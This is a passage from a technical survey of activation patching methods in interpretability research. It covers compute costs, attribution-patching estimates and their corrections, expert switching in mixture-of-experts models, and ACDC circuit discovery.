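A patching sweep repeats much of the same computation. A patch at layer 60 and token 700 can't change activations at earlier layers or earlier tokens, so the researcher can save those activations once and restart each run from the patch. On average, half the layers and half the positions remain to compute, which cuts the computation to about a quarter without approximation.

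Reusing earlier computation saves far more when the two prompts are identical until near the end. If they first differ at token 901, patches before that point do nothing, so the researcher only has to patch 100 positions, and no run has to recompute more than 100 tokens. The sweep then takes about 1.1 GPU-hours. It therefore helps to put the difference late when possible, but an auditor comparing two sets of developer's instructions usually can't, because the instructions come at the start of the conversation.

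Batching, or running many patches at once, reduces the time a GPU spends fetching weights from memory, though the amount of arithmetic stays the same. The estimates here assume large batches, but these need additional memory, which is scarce when the model is big. For example, *Weight Patching* (2026) reports patching in batches of 10 on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but one at a time on a model with 13 billion.

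A coarse-to-fine search reduces the number of patches. The researcher could first patch whole layers over blocks of 50 tokens, which takes 2,000 runs, then patch each unit at each position in the ten most promising combinations of layer and block. Each combination has 65 units at 50 positions, so the second stage takes 32,500 runs.

| Sweep of the hypothetical model | Equivalent full passes | GPU-hours per pair |
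|---|---|---|
| Every neuron | 5 billion | 350,000 |
| Every head and MLP | 6.5 million | 450 |
| The same, reusing earlier computation | 1.6 million | 113 |
| The same, with prompts that first differ at token 901 | 16,000 | 1.1 |
| Coarse-to-fine search, without reuse | 34,500 | 2.4 |

The first three exact sweeps of heads and MLPs produce the same results, apart from rounding. A coarse-to-fine search may produce different ones, because a helpful head and a harmful head in the same block can cancel each other out, and the researcher would then never look inside that block. Kramár and colleagues instead rank the units with a fast gradient-based estimate and patch only the highest-ranked.

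Many studies search much less than this. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes scanning 8 layers at three positions on 128 questions, then choosing one layer at each of two positions for the main test on 512 other questions. A search like this can show that the chosen layers and positions matter, but it provides very little evidence about those left out.

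### Running a model that doesn't fit on one machine

The arithmetic depends on the active parameters, but all of the model's weights have to be in memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). A pass through it takes about half as much arithmetic as a pass through Chinchilla, but its weights take up almost ten times as much space at the same precision. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Even at 4 bits each, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, or 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting activations. Willison reported that someone ran Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory by reading the necessary weights from disk for each token, but this would be far too slow for a sweep.

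Engineers split the weights of a very large model over many GPUs, often across several machines. In a common arrangement called tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of a weight matrix and computes part of the result, and then the GPUs combine their parts. If a researcher saves an activation from one GPU before the GPUs combine their results, the saved copy is incomplete. Patching after that point requires making the same change on all of the GPUs. Goodfire avoided saving incomplete activations by saving the residual stream only after the GPUs had combined their results.

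Storing the activations is usually easier. The space needed is the number of tokens, times the length of each vector, times the number of layers, times the bytes per number. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, work through a case with 1,500 tokens, vectors of 8,192 numbers, 80 layers and 2 bytes per number:

$$1{,}500 \times 8{,}192 \times 80 \times 2 \approx 1.97 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

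Saving the attention outputs, MLP outputs and layer outputs takes three times as much storage. In the hypothetical model, saving every neuron's activation would take 10 gigabytes per prompt, or 10 terabytes for a thousand prompts, which is inconvenient but feasible. Training a dictionary takes much more data. Goodfire's activations for 3 billion tokens, from a single layer, filled about 33 terabytes after compression.

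The software that serves models to users also makes patching harder. Inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang are fast partly because they don't preserve the intermediate values that a researcher wants. They join tokens from unrelated requests into one batch and cut long prompts into chunks. They also replay prerecorded sequences of GPU instructions, which makes extra code hard to insert. Fast attention code merges several steps and never writes out the full attention pattern, so a researcher who wants to patch the pattern has to use slower code.

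Goodfire modified SGLang to record which token each activation came from, and did not use the prerecorded instructions. In patching, an error in these records could put an activation into the wrong prompt, and the result might still look plausible.

Rounding adds noise to patching measurements. Computers store activations with limited precision, and the last digits can depend on the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which may change with the size of the batch. If two runs of the same prompt differ by 0.05 logits, the researcher can't detect a smaller effect from a single pair of runs, and many individual neurons probably have effects that small. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can also send a token to a different expert.

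Averaging over many pairs helps, and so do controls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* describes controls such as replacing activations with themselves and comparing each patched output with an unpatched one from the same batch. Researchers may also store the weights at lower precision to save memory, but then their findings, strictly speaking, apply only to the rounded copy. This matters less if users receive the rounded copy too.

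A developer's researchers can usually get the hardware, but they have to compete for it. While GPUs spend hundreds of hours on one pair of prompts, they can't serve paying customers or train the next model. A very large model also has to stay loaded on all its GPUs between experiments, while the researcher interprets the last result.

### The Chinchilla study

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tested whether methods developed on models like GPT-2 small would work on Chinchilla, a much larger model. They studied how Chinchilla finds the letter that goes with the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and set aside how it identifies that answer.

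Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and the researchers patched only some of its components. To choose them, they calculated how much each component contributed directly to the logits. This took one forward pass per prompt, because the logits are a sum of the components' contributions once the final rescaling is fixed. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect, then patched these individually and all together. Patching them together recovered most of the model's performance on the six topics they had chosen.

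Patching components individually revealed effects that their direct contributions did not show. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect, mostly because it carried information about the correct answer's text to the last token, where other heads used it. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this.

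The most interesting group were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the correct answer and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could reduce these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance, and guessed that the dimensions encoded a position in a list, such as "second item". To test this, they replaced the line breaks between options with semicolons, which made no significant difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the model did badly at the task and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

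The heads therefore use something like a position in a list, but also something specific to the letters A to D. Patching worked well on a 70-billion-parameter model, but the description of what the heads were doing was only partly right.

### The largest studies since then

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct appears to be the largest model of known size in a published patching study. It was used in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), which studied how models track what characters in a story believe. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

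The researchers did most of their work on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one experiment, the answer to the original story was "coffee" and the answer to a second story, with different drinks in a different order, was "tea". When they patched the last token's residual stream from the second story into the first after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they patched it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers the activation apparently encodes something like "the drink mentioned first", and the model looks up which drink that is later. This is much better evidence than a restored answer would be, because the researchers had predicted this specific wrong answer.

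The researchers repeated the experiments on the 405-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights and found the same mechanism. They patched only whole residual stream vectors, and only at a few chosen tokens, so they learned where information was but not which heads or neurons had put it there. In the smaller Llama they had also patched selected directions within those vectors, which required training on examples for each experiment. They didn't do this on the largest model because they lacked the compute.

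By late 2026, researchers had studied the internals of still larger models, but mostly by reading and steering activations rather than patching them. Goodfire announced sparse autoencoders for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, and later trained one on Kimi K2 Thinking and used its features to steer the model's chain of thought. This is probably partly because patching takes more compute. A researcher can read every layer in one forward pass but needs a new pass for each place they patch. Reading every layer at once can save a lot of time even on a small model. Desai and colleagues sped up one reading method on an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.6 to about 25 tokens per second, mainly by no longer rerunning the model for each layer.

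Most patching experiments from 2026 use much smaller models, such as those with 3 to 4 billion parameters in the study of help-seeking. *PatchBench* (2026) includes a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama-4-Scout, alongside four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. However, it applies the term "activation patching" to steering methods, so its results provide little evidence about patching between two runs.

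### Shared tools and closed models

Researchers often study models weaker than the best available ones, partly because they lack the hardware to run better models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, even though much better open models were available. Their solution was for researchers to share hardware.

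Researchers use NNsight, a Python library, to write experiments such as "replace the output of layer 16 at the last token". The library turns each experiment into a graph of operations that another computer can run. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large models loaded on its own GPUs. It receives the graph, inserts the operations into the model's forward pass and returns only the results the researcher asked for. Several people can use one copy of a model because each person's changes last only for their own run.

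NNsight adds little delay. It took 0.335 seconds to patch a batch of 32 sentences in Llama-3.1-8B, while three other tools took between 0.332 and 0.352 seconds. Running an experiment remotely added a roughly constant communication delay, but was faster than using the researchers' own cluster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured this on models of up to 66 billion parameters, so the delay may be different for the largest models. Calculating the score on NDIF's machines is important because otherwise each patch would require sending whole activations over the network in both directions.

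NDIF is free to use, and the largest model it lists is the full DeepSeek R1. A newer tool, *vLLM-lens*, works inside the vLLM inference server and can handle models split over several machines. It supports probes and steering directly, but researchers have to edit its code to intervene elsewhere in the model.

None of these tools gives outsiders access to closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, so for now only the developer's staff and people it admits can run patching experiments on them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could offer a similar service without revealing its weights, and encourage companies to do so. Since at least 2021, Anthropic has had an internal system, Garçon, that lets researchers run arbitrary code inside a model, so each researcher needs a separate copy, which is expensive. Anthropic patched Claude 3.5 Haiku in its circuit-tracing experiments but hasn't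 published the model's size, so someone may already have patched a model larger than Llama-3.1-405B.

### Do findings on smaller models carry over?

If findings carried over reliably from small models, researchers could avoid most of the expense and engineering work of patching very large ones. The belief-tracking study is encouraging because Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters, from two families. But they only examined models that answered over 80% of the questions correctly, and many smaller models failed. The details also varied within the same model. On a different set of stories, the 70-billion-parameter model seemed to use the same steps but represented the information along different directions, so a detector built from the first directions might have failed on the second set.

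A small model may also lack the ability researchers want to study. When scored on the letter it chose, Chinchilla got 68% of the multiple-choice questions right, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family got 26%, little better than guessing. The smaller model had no working "correct letter" heads to find. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that it failed more because such questions were rare in the training data than because the task was difficult. By 2026, researchers could study multiple-choice answering in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, so some abilities that once required a large model no longer do. But the newest abilities of frontier models, which are often the ones that matter for safety, may still be missing from models that are inexpensive to study.

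Models of different sizes can also differ in design. According to Raschka, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. A claim about which token a head attends to therefore has no direct equivalent in those layers. Moonshot replaced the attention mechanism in the other 24 layers when it released K3.1 Pro a little over three months later. Training matters too. Goodfire found that steering DeepSeek R1 took some new ideas because it behaved differently from models not trained to reason at length.

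The reliability of a patching method can change with model size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising agreed much less in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small when the corrupted prompts used unrelated names.

The most practical compromise is to develop a hypothesis on a smaller model and test its predictions on the large one. Suppose a researcher predicts which layers of the hypothetical model carry a piece of information at the last token. Testing all 100 layers on 80 pairs takes 8,000 passes, or about 33 minutes of GPU time. The test takes so little compute that the difficulty is getting access to a loaded model and software that can patch it correctly.

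## Estimating patching effects with gradients

Testing a few layers takes little compute, but a researcher who has no hypothesis about which layers matter would otherwise have to run millions of patches. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, uses a gradient to estimate the effects of all those patches at once, so the researcher only has to run the ones that look important. Engineers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network they could delete.

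### Where the estimate comes from

Treat the metric $M$ as a function of one component's activation, with the prompt and the rest of the model fixed. Let $a$ be the activation in the original run and $a'$ its replacement from the other run. Exact patching measures $\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

$$M(a') = M(a) + (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M(a) + \text{terms in higher powers of } (a' - a).$$

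If the change is small, or $M$ is close to a straight line, the higher terms matter little. Dropping them leaves the estimate

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M(a).$$

In the capitals example, suppose a component's activation is (2, 1) in the France run and (0, 4) in the Italy run, and the gradient of the logit difference in the France run is (0.5, −0.3). The change in activation is (−2, 3), so the estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.3) = −1.9. Patching the Italy activation into the France run (noising) should therefore reduce the preference for "Paris" by about 1.9 logits. For denoising, the researcher takes the gradient in the Italy run instead.

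One forward pass on each prompt gives every component's $a$ and $a'$. One backward pass from the metric gives all the gradients, because the chain rule, as in training, requires the gradient at each activation to calculate the ones before it. After that, each component needs only a dot product. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the whole calculation takes about as long as four forward passes, whether the model has a hundred components or five billion. For the hypothetical model in the previous section, that is about a second of GPU time per pair of prompts, compared with 450 hours for the exact sweep of heads and MLPs. The gradient method needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the forward pass's activations until the backward pass has used them.

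### Two ways to miss an important component

The estimate fails when the slope at the starting point differs greatly from the average slope along the path. Suppose the metric is the sigmoid of a single activation, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, and the patch moves the activation from 6 to −6. The metric falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a true effect of about −0.995. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 6, with a slope of only 0.0025, so the estimate is −12 × 0.0025, or about −0.03. The component would therefore rank near the bottom, even though patching it moves the metric across almost its full range.

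The gradient can also overestimate an effect. Moving the activation from 0 to 6 gives an estimate of 1.5, three times the true effect of 0.498. Kramár and colleagues point out that overestimates do little harm, because researchers discover them when they run the exact patch. But researchers may never run the exact patch on a component whose effect was underestimated.

Averaging the slope at several points along the path works much better. With four equal steps from 6 to −6, the midpoints are 4.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −4.5, with slopes of 0.011, 0.149, 0.149 and 0.011. Their average is 0.080, which gives an estimate of −0.96. This is a simple form of integrated gradients. However, each point needs its own forward and backward pass.

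Saturation is common in attention. If a head puts nearly all its weight on "France", a small change to its query has almost no effect on the attention, so the gradient is close to zero. But patching in the query from the Italy run might still move the attention to a different token.

A component can also disappear from the ranking because its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a patch raises the logit difference by 2.0 through the component's direct effect on the output, and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers that respond to the change. The true total is +0.2. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −1.98, the estimated total is +0.02, a tenth of the true value.

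### AtP*

Kramár and colleagues designed a variant, AtP*, that addresses both failures. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there onwards. If $w_s$ is the original weight on position $s$ and $w'_s$ is the weight after patching the query, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \sum_s (w'_s - w_s)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_s}.$$

The saturated step no longer depends on a slope. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

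GradDrop addresses cancellation by running the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the component above is in layer 10 of a 24-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 15. Blocking layer 15 gives an estimate of 2.0, blocking layer 10 gives zero, and blocking any of the other 22 layers gives 0.02 as before. GradDrop divides the sum by 23 rather than 24, because a component always scores zero when its own layer is blocked. The result is 0.11, much closer to the true 0.2. GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer, or about half that much computation if the software reuses intermediate results.

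Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One pair of prompts asked which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in, and another resembled the Mary and John sentences. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives, which included patching components in random order, in random subsets and in blocks. AtP* was better than attribution patching at finding the small minority of components that attribution patching ranked too low. Both methods were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many pairs, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

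These results concern the ranking, and Kramár and colleagues did not measure how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. They also tested only fairly small units and expect gradients to work less well for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change.

AtP* can still miss components, so the AtP* paper also gives a way to bound the size of any missed effect. The researcher sets aside the top-ranked components (1,024 in the paper's example) and patches random subsets of the rest. If patching subsets that contain a particular head lowers the metric by 0.31 on average, and patching subsets without it lowers the metric by 0.30, the head's own effect is about 0.01. A statistical test turns these differences into an upper bound, such as 99% confidence that no remaining component has an effect above 0.05. The bound assumes that the effects within a subset roughly add up. It also applies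 to components patched one at a time, so two heads that compensate for each other could both fall below it and still matter together.

### Scoring connections

Path patching shows which later components use what an earlier one wrote, but it needs separate runs for each connection. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) counts over 79,000 connections, or edges, in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and scores them separately for 64 kinds of addition problem. Patching each edge exactly would take about five million runs, even with only one pair of prompts per kind of problem.

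Edge attribution patching, which Aaquib Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates all these effects from the same three passes. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it multiplies the change in what $u$ writes by the gradient at the input to $v$:

$$\hat\Delta_{u \to v} = (u' - u) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial\,(\text{input to } v)}.$$

Edge attribution patching can fail through saturation, just as the component version can, so Michael Hanna and colleagues combined it with integrated gradients in 2024. In one form of the combined method, the researcher moves all activations together from their values in one run to their values in the other, in perhaps five or ten steps, and averages the gradients. The number of passes depends only on the number of steps. But because all the activations change at once, an edge's score also includes its interactions with the other changes,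 so it doesn't estimate the effect of patching that edge alone.

Moving one component at a time removes this problem, but the estimate then takes more compute than the exact patching it is meant to replace. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps for each head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while exact patching would take 1,024 forward passes.

### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

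In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, proposed keeping one more term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = a' - a$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. This matrix would be enormous, but a second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ without building it.

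The size of the new term relative to the original estimate is their reliability score:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A score near 0 suggests the original estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. The recommended procedure is to screen all components with attribution patching, flag those with a high score, and correct only the flagged ones.

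In the sigmoid example the score is about 6, so the method would flag the component. The correction only changes the estimate from −0.03 to −0.21, because even the second derivative at 6 contains little information about the steep part of the curve. Zhang and Wang therefore also offer a version that divides the path into steps and corrects each one, which gives −0.99 with five steps.

They tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

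| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John sentences | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John sentences | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John sentences | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well in some cases. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised its rank to 12th. But in Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single step more than doubled the error.

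The correction, integrated gradients applied to one head at a time, hardly helped with facts. Its estimate should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but with ten steps the error on facts in Gemma-2-2B was still 40.6%. Either this task needs many more steps or the error comes from something other than smooth curvature. The corruption may be part of the cause, since it replaced the third token with a random one instead of a comparable name.

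Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component, and that AtP* falls short because it only handles the nearest nonlinear step. Their measurements support the claim about later layers. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, AtP* cut the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the second-derivative correction cut it to 1.0%. This comparison is weaker evidence because they had to write their own version of AtP*. They describe its GradDrop step as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region" changes, whereas the original blocks gradients through one layer at a time.

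The amount of computation is a bigger problem. Zhang and Wang describe a way to get the corrections for all components from one shared product, in which every activation changes at once. For component $i$, this gives $\sum_j \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$, which includes its interactions with every other component, but the correction is only the $j = i$ term. A separate product for each component avoids these interactions but takes longer than an exact patch.

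### Correcting the estimate with a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that one second-derivative product on Qwen3-8B took as long as about 15 exact patches. It introduces a method that uses exact patches on some components to learn what kind of errors attribution patching makes, then corrects the estimates for the rest.

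In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error on the test prompts. The errors on a single prompt were mostly in the same direction, and the same components tended to have similar errors on other prompts.

For a single prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in a layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch 64 neurons exactly, drawn equally from all the groups.
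3. Find the median error in this sample and add it to the estimate for every unpatched neuron.
4. Spend the rest of the budget, another 192 patches, on the neurons with the largest estimates.

The median matters because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.20, so shifting the estimates by the mean would make most of them less accurate. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

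The baseline used the same running time to replace the largest estimates with exact patching results and left the rest uncorrected. The new method's average error was 17–26% lower on Gemma-2-9B, 11–24% lower on Qwen3-14B and 14–18% lower on Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B result for the Mary and John sentences comes from only ten prompts.

They also timed the competing methods on Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons. For the Mary and John sentences, the results were:

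| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching only | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Plus exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| The same, with AtP* estimates | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| One-step second-derivative correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step second-derivative correction | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Sample, shift and exact patches | 0.95% | 2.7 |
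| Exact patches of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

The error here is the sum of the individual errors divided by the sum of the true effects. The derivative methods corrected only 256 neurons, yet the five-step version took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. It is therefore hard to justify correcting flagged components with second derivatives when the researcher could patch them instead.

The table also shows that the plain estimates were already good for neurons. Both the new method and its baseline found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so a researcher who only wants a shortlist gains little from the new method. It matters more to someone who needs accurate estimates for thousands of neurons.

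Another way to save time is to correct errors that recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues took 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, then used them to correct each attention head's average estimated effect on 100 new prompts, without patching anything there. For facts, this cut the error of the averages by 75–79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the Mary and John sentences, it raised the error by 52% in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the measurements were skewed towards heads with large estimates. Where the correction helped, they project that it would make up for the time spent on measurements after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For a shorter study, they found it better to use that time for more exact patches.

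### When the model switches experts

All these corrections assume that the metric changes smoothly, which may not be true in a mixture of experts, because a patch can change which experts (sub-networks) the later layers select. If the sigmoid in the earlier example were replaced with a step that equals 1 for positive activations and 0 for negative ones, moving from 6 to −6 would change the metric by −1. But the slope would be zero on both sides of the step, so averaging it at four points or four thousand would still give an estimate of zero.

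In November 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues examined this in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B-it. Both models use eight experts per token in each mixture layer, chosen from 256 in Qwen and 128 in Gemma. They replaced an active expert with an inactive one in up to three layers at the last token, and measured the change in the logit difference between two answers to a multiple-choice question. This isn't quite activation patching, since the replacement doesn't come from a second prompt, but a patch that changes the input to later routers raises the same difficulty.

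When they replaced experts in two or three layers together, at least one later layer switched experts in 91.5% of cases in Qwen and 83.5% in Gemma. When they repeated the experiment but forced later layers to keep their original experts, the error of a five-step second-derivative estimate fell from 0.055 to 0.0002 logits in Qwen and from 0.122 to 0.0014 in Gemma. The effects stayed at over 90% of their usual size, so the error didn't fall merely because the effects were smaller. Without this restriction, going from five steps to twenty barely reduced the error. This is strong evidence that expert switching causes most of the error in these experiments.

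Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that accounts for switching between experts. They record the router scores and the experts' outputs, including those of unused experts, and use them in a simplified model of the later layers. They run it twice, once letting the choice of experts change and once keeping it fixed, and add the difference between the results to a one-step second-derivative estimate. Across three sets of questions, the predictor's error was 60–63% lower than the five-step estimate's in Qwen and 22–47% lower in Gemma.

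Better estimates also improved the shortlist in Qwen. Out of 32 combinations of replacements, the predictor found on average 79% of the five with the largest effects, compared with 63% for the five-step estimate. In Gemma the figures were 83% and 78%, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error. The predictor takes more compute than running the replacements directly, so for now it is mainly useful for explaining the error.

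### Training a model to predict the outcome

A language model can also learn to predict patching results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025) uses the results of exact patching experiments as training examples. The model being trained receives the original prompt, the location of the patch and the new activation, which replaces a word's vector in its input. It must predict whether the answer will change and what the new answer will be.

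Li and colleagues found that, for this and two other kinds of explanation, a model generally learned to explain its own computations better than a different model learned to explain them, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that the training uses something the model already represents about itself.

Training a model to predict patching results isn't yet a substitute for attribution patching. Li and colleagues patched a quarter of the layers at a time to get enough cases where the answer changed, so the predictions can't isolate the effect of a single head or neuron. Whether the answer changed is also a much cruder measure than the change in logits. And the exact patches still have to be run first to create the training data.

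### Which estimates to confirm

The published error rates come from fairly small models. AtP* was tested on models with up to 12 billion parameters, the second-derivative correction at 9 billion and the calibrated correction at 32 billion. Qwen3.6 has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion. A researcher working on a very large model should therefore measure the error on that model instead of relying on these figures. This is practical because a thousand exact patches on the hypothetical model take about four minutes of GPU time.

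A reasonable procedure, based mainly on the advice of Kramár and colleagues and the October timings, would be:

1. Decide whether an estimate is necessary. For whole layers and a short prompt, patch everything exactly.
2. Choose the smallest effect that would matter, before seeing any results.
3. Run attribution patching on every pair of prompts, and take absolute values before averaging so that opposite effects don't cancel. Recompute the attention weights for queries and keys. If there is only one pair, use GradDrop too.
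4. Patch about 64 components exactly, drawn from the whole range of estimates. If the errors mostly lean one way, add their median to the other estimates. If they are large and irregular, plan to confirm many more components.
5. Patch the components with the largest estimates exactly, in descending order, until a long run of them falls below the chosen threshold.
6. Check small estimates that look suspicious. These include queries and keys that would move a lot of attention, and components with a large direct effect on the logits but a small estimated total.
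7. In a mixture of experts, record which experts each exact patch activates. Where the later choices change, repeat the patch with the original experts held fixed, to see how much of the effect comes from switching.
8. Patch random subsets of the remaining components to get a ceiling on the effects still missing. If the ceiling is above the threshold, run more subsets to tighten it, or go back to step 5 and confirm more components. Publish the final ceiling with the results, since an auditor will need to know how large a missed effect could be.

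## Testing whether an explanation of the model is true

Even a confirmed list of components with large effects doesn't explain how the model does a task. The researcher still has to propose which components form a circuit and what each one does, then test whether this explanation is true.

### From patching scores to a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow that several circuit studies have followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts and a metric, then decide which units to study. They patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't need, then work out what the remaining components do. The best-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for sentences that mention Mary once and John twice, where the model should answer "Mary".

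A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 attention heads they had selected into seven classes. At the second "John", "duplicate token" heads attend back to the first one and detect the repetition. Induction heads also detect it, but through a different mechanism that relies on heads that copy information from each token to the next. The S-inhibition heads carry the result to the last position, where the name movers use it.

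The researchers tested these descriptions separately from the selection. They calculated what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. Over 95% of the time, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also predicted that if the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. This is good evidence for the general idea, although the researchers admit that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

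The circuit contains no MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first reduced performance only slightly, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit leaves part of the computation unexplained.

### How ACDC prunes connections

Conmy and colleagues automated the selection step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery):

1. Draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Choose a threshold $\tau$.
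2. Start at the output. Take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the pruned graph. If removing the edge raises it by less than $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat for the other edges, moving back towards the input.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

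ACDC's decision about each edge depends on which edges it has already deleted. If two edges can each supply the answer, ACDC deletes the first one it tests, because the second compensates, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit contains only half of the mechanism, and which half depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed the result. ACDC also needs a separate run for every edge, so many researchers now rank edges with gradients instead.

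### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is replaced with its average activation.

- Faithfulness: $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$, so the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: for every set of components $K$ in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small. Removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model should do similar damage. If the model copes much better, it has relevant components that the circuit lacks.
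- Minimality: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. The set $K$ is necessary because a backup component looks useless until the components it backs up are gone.

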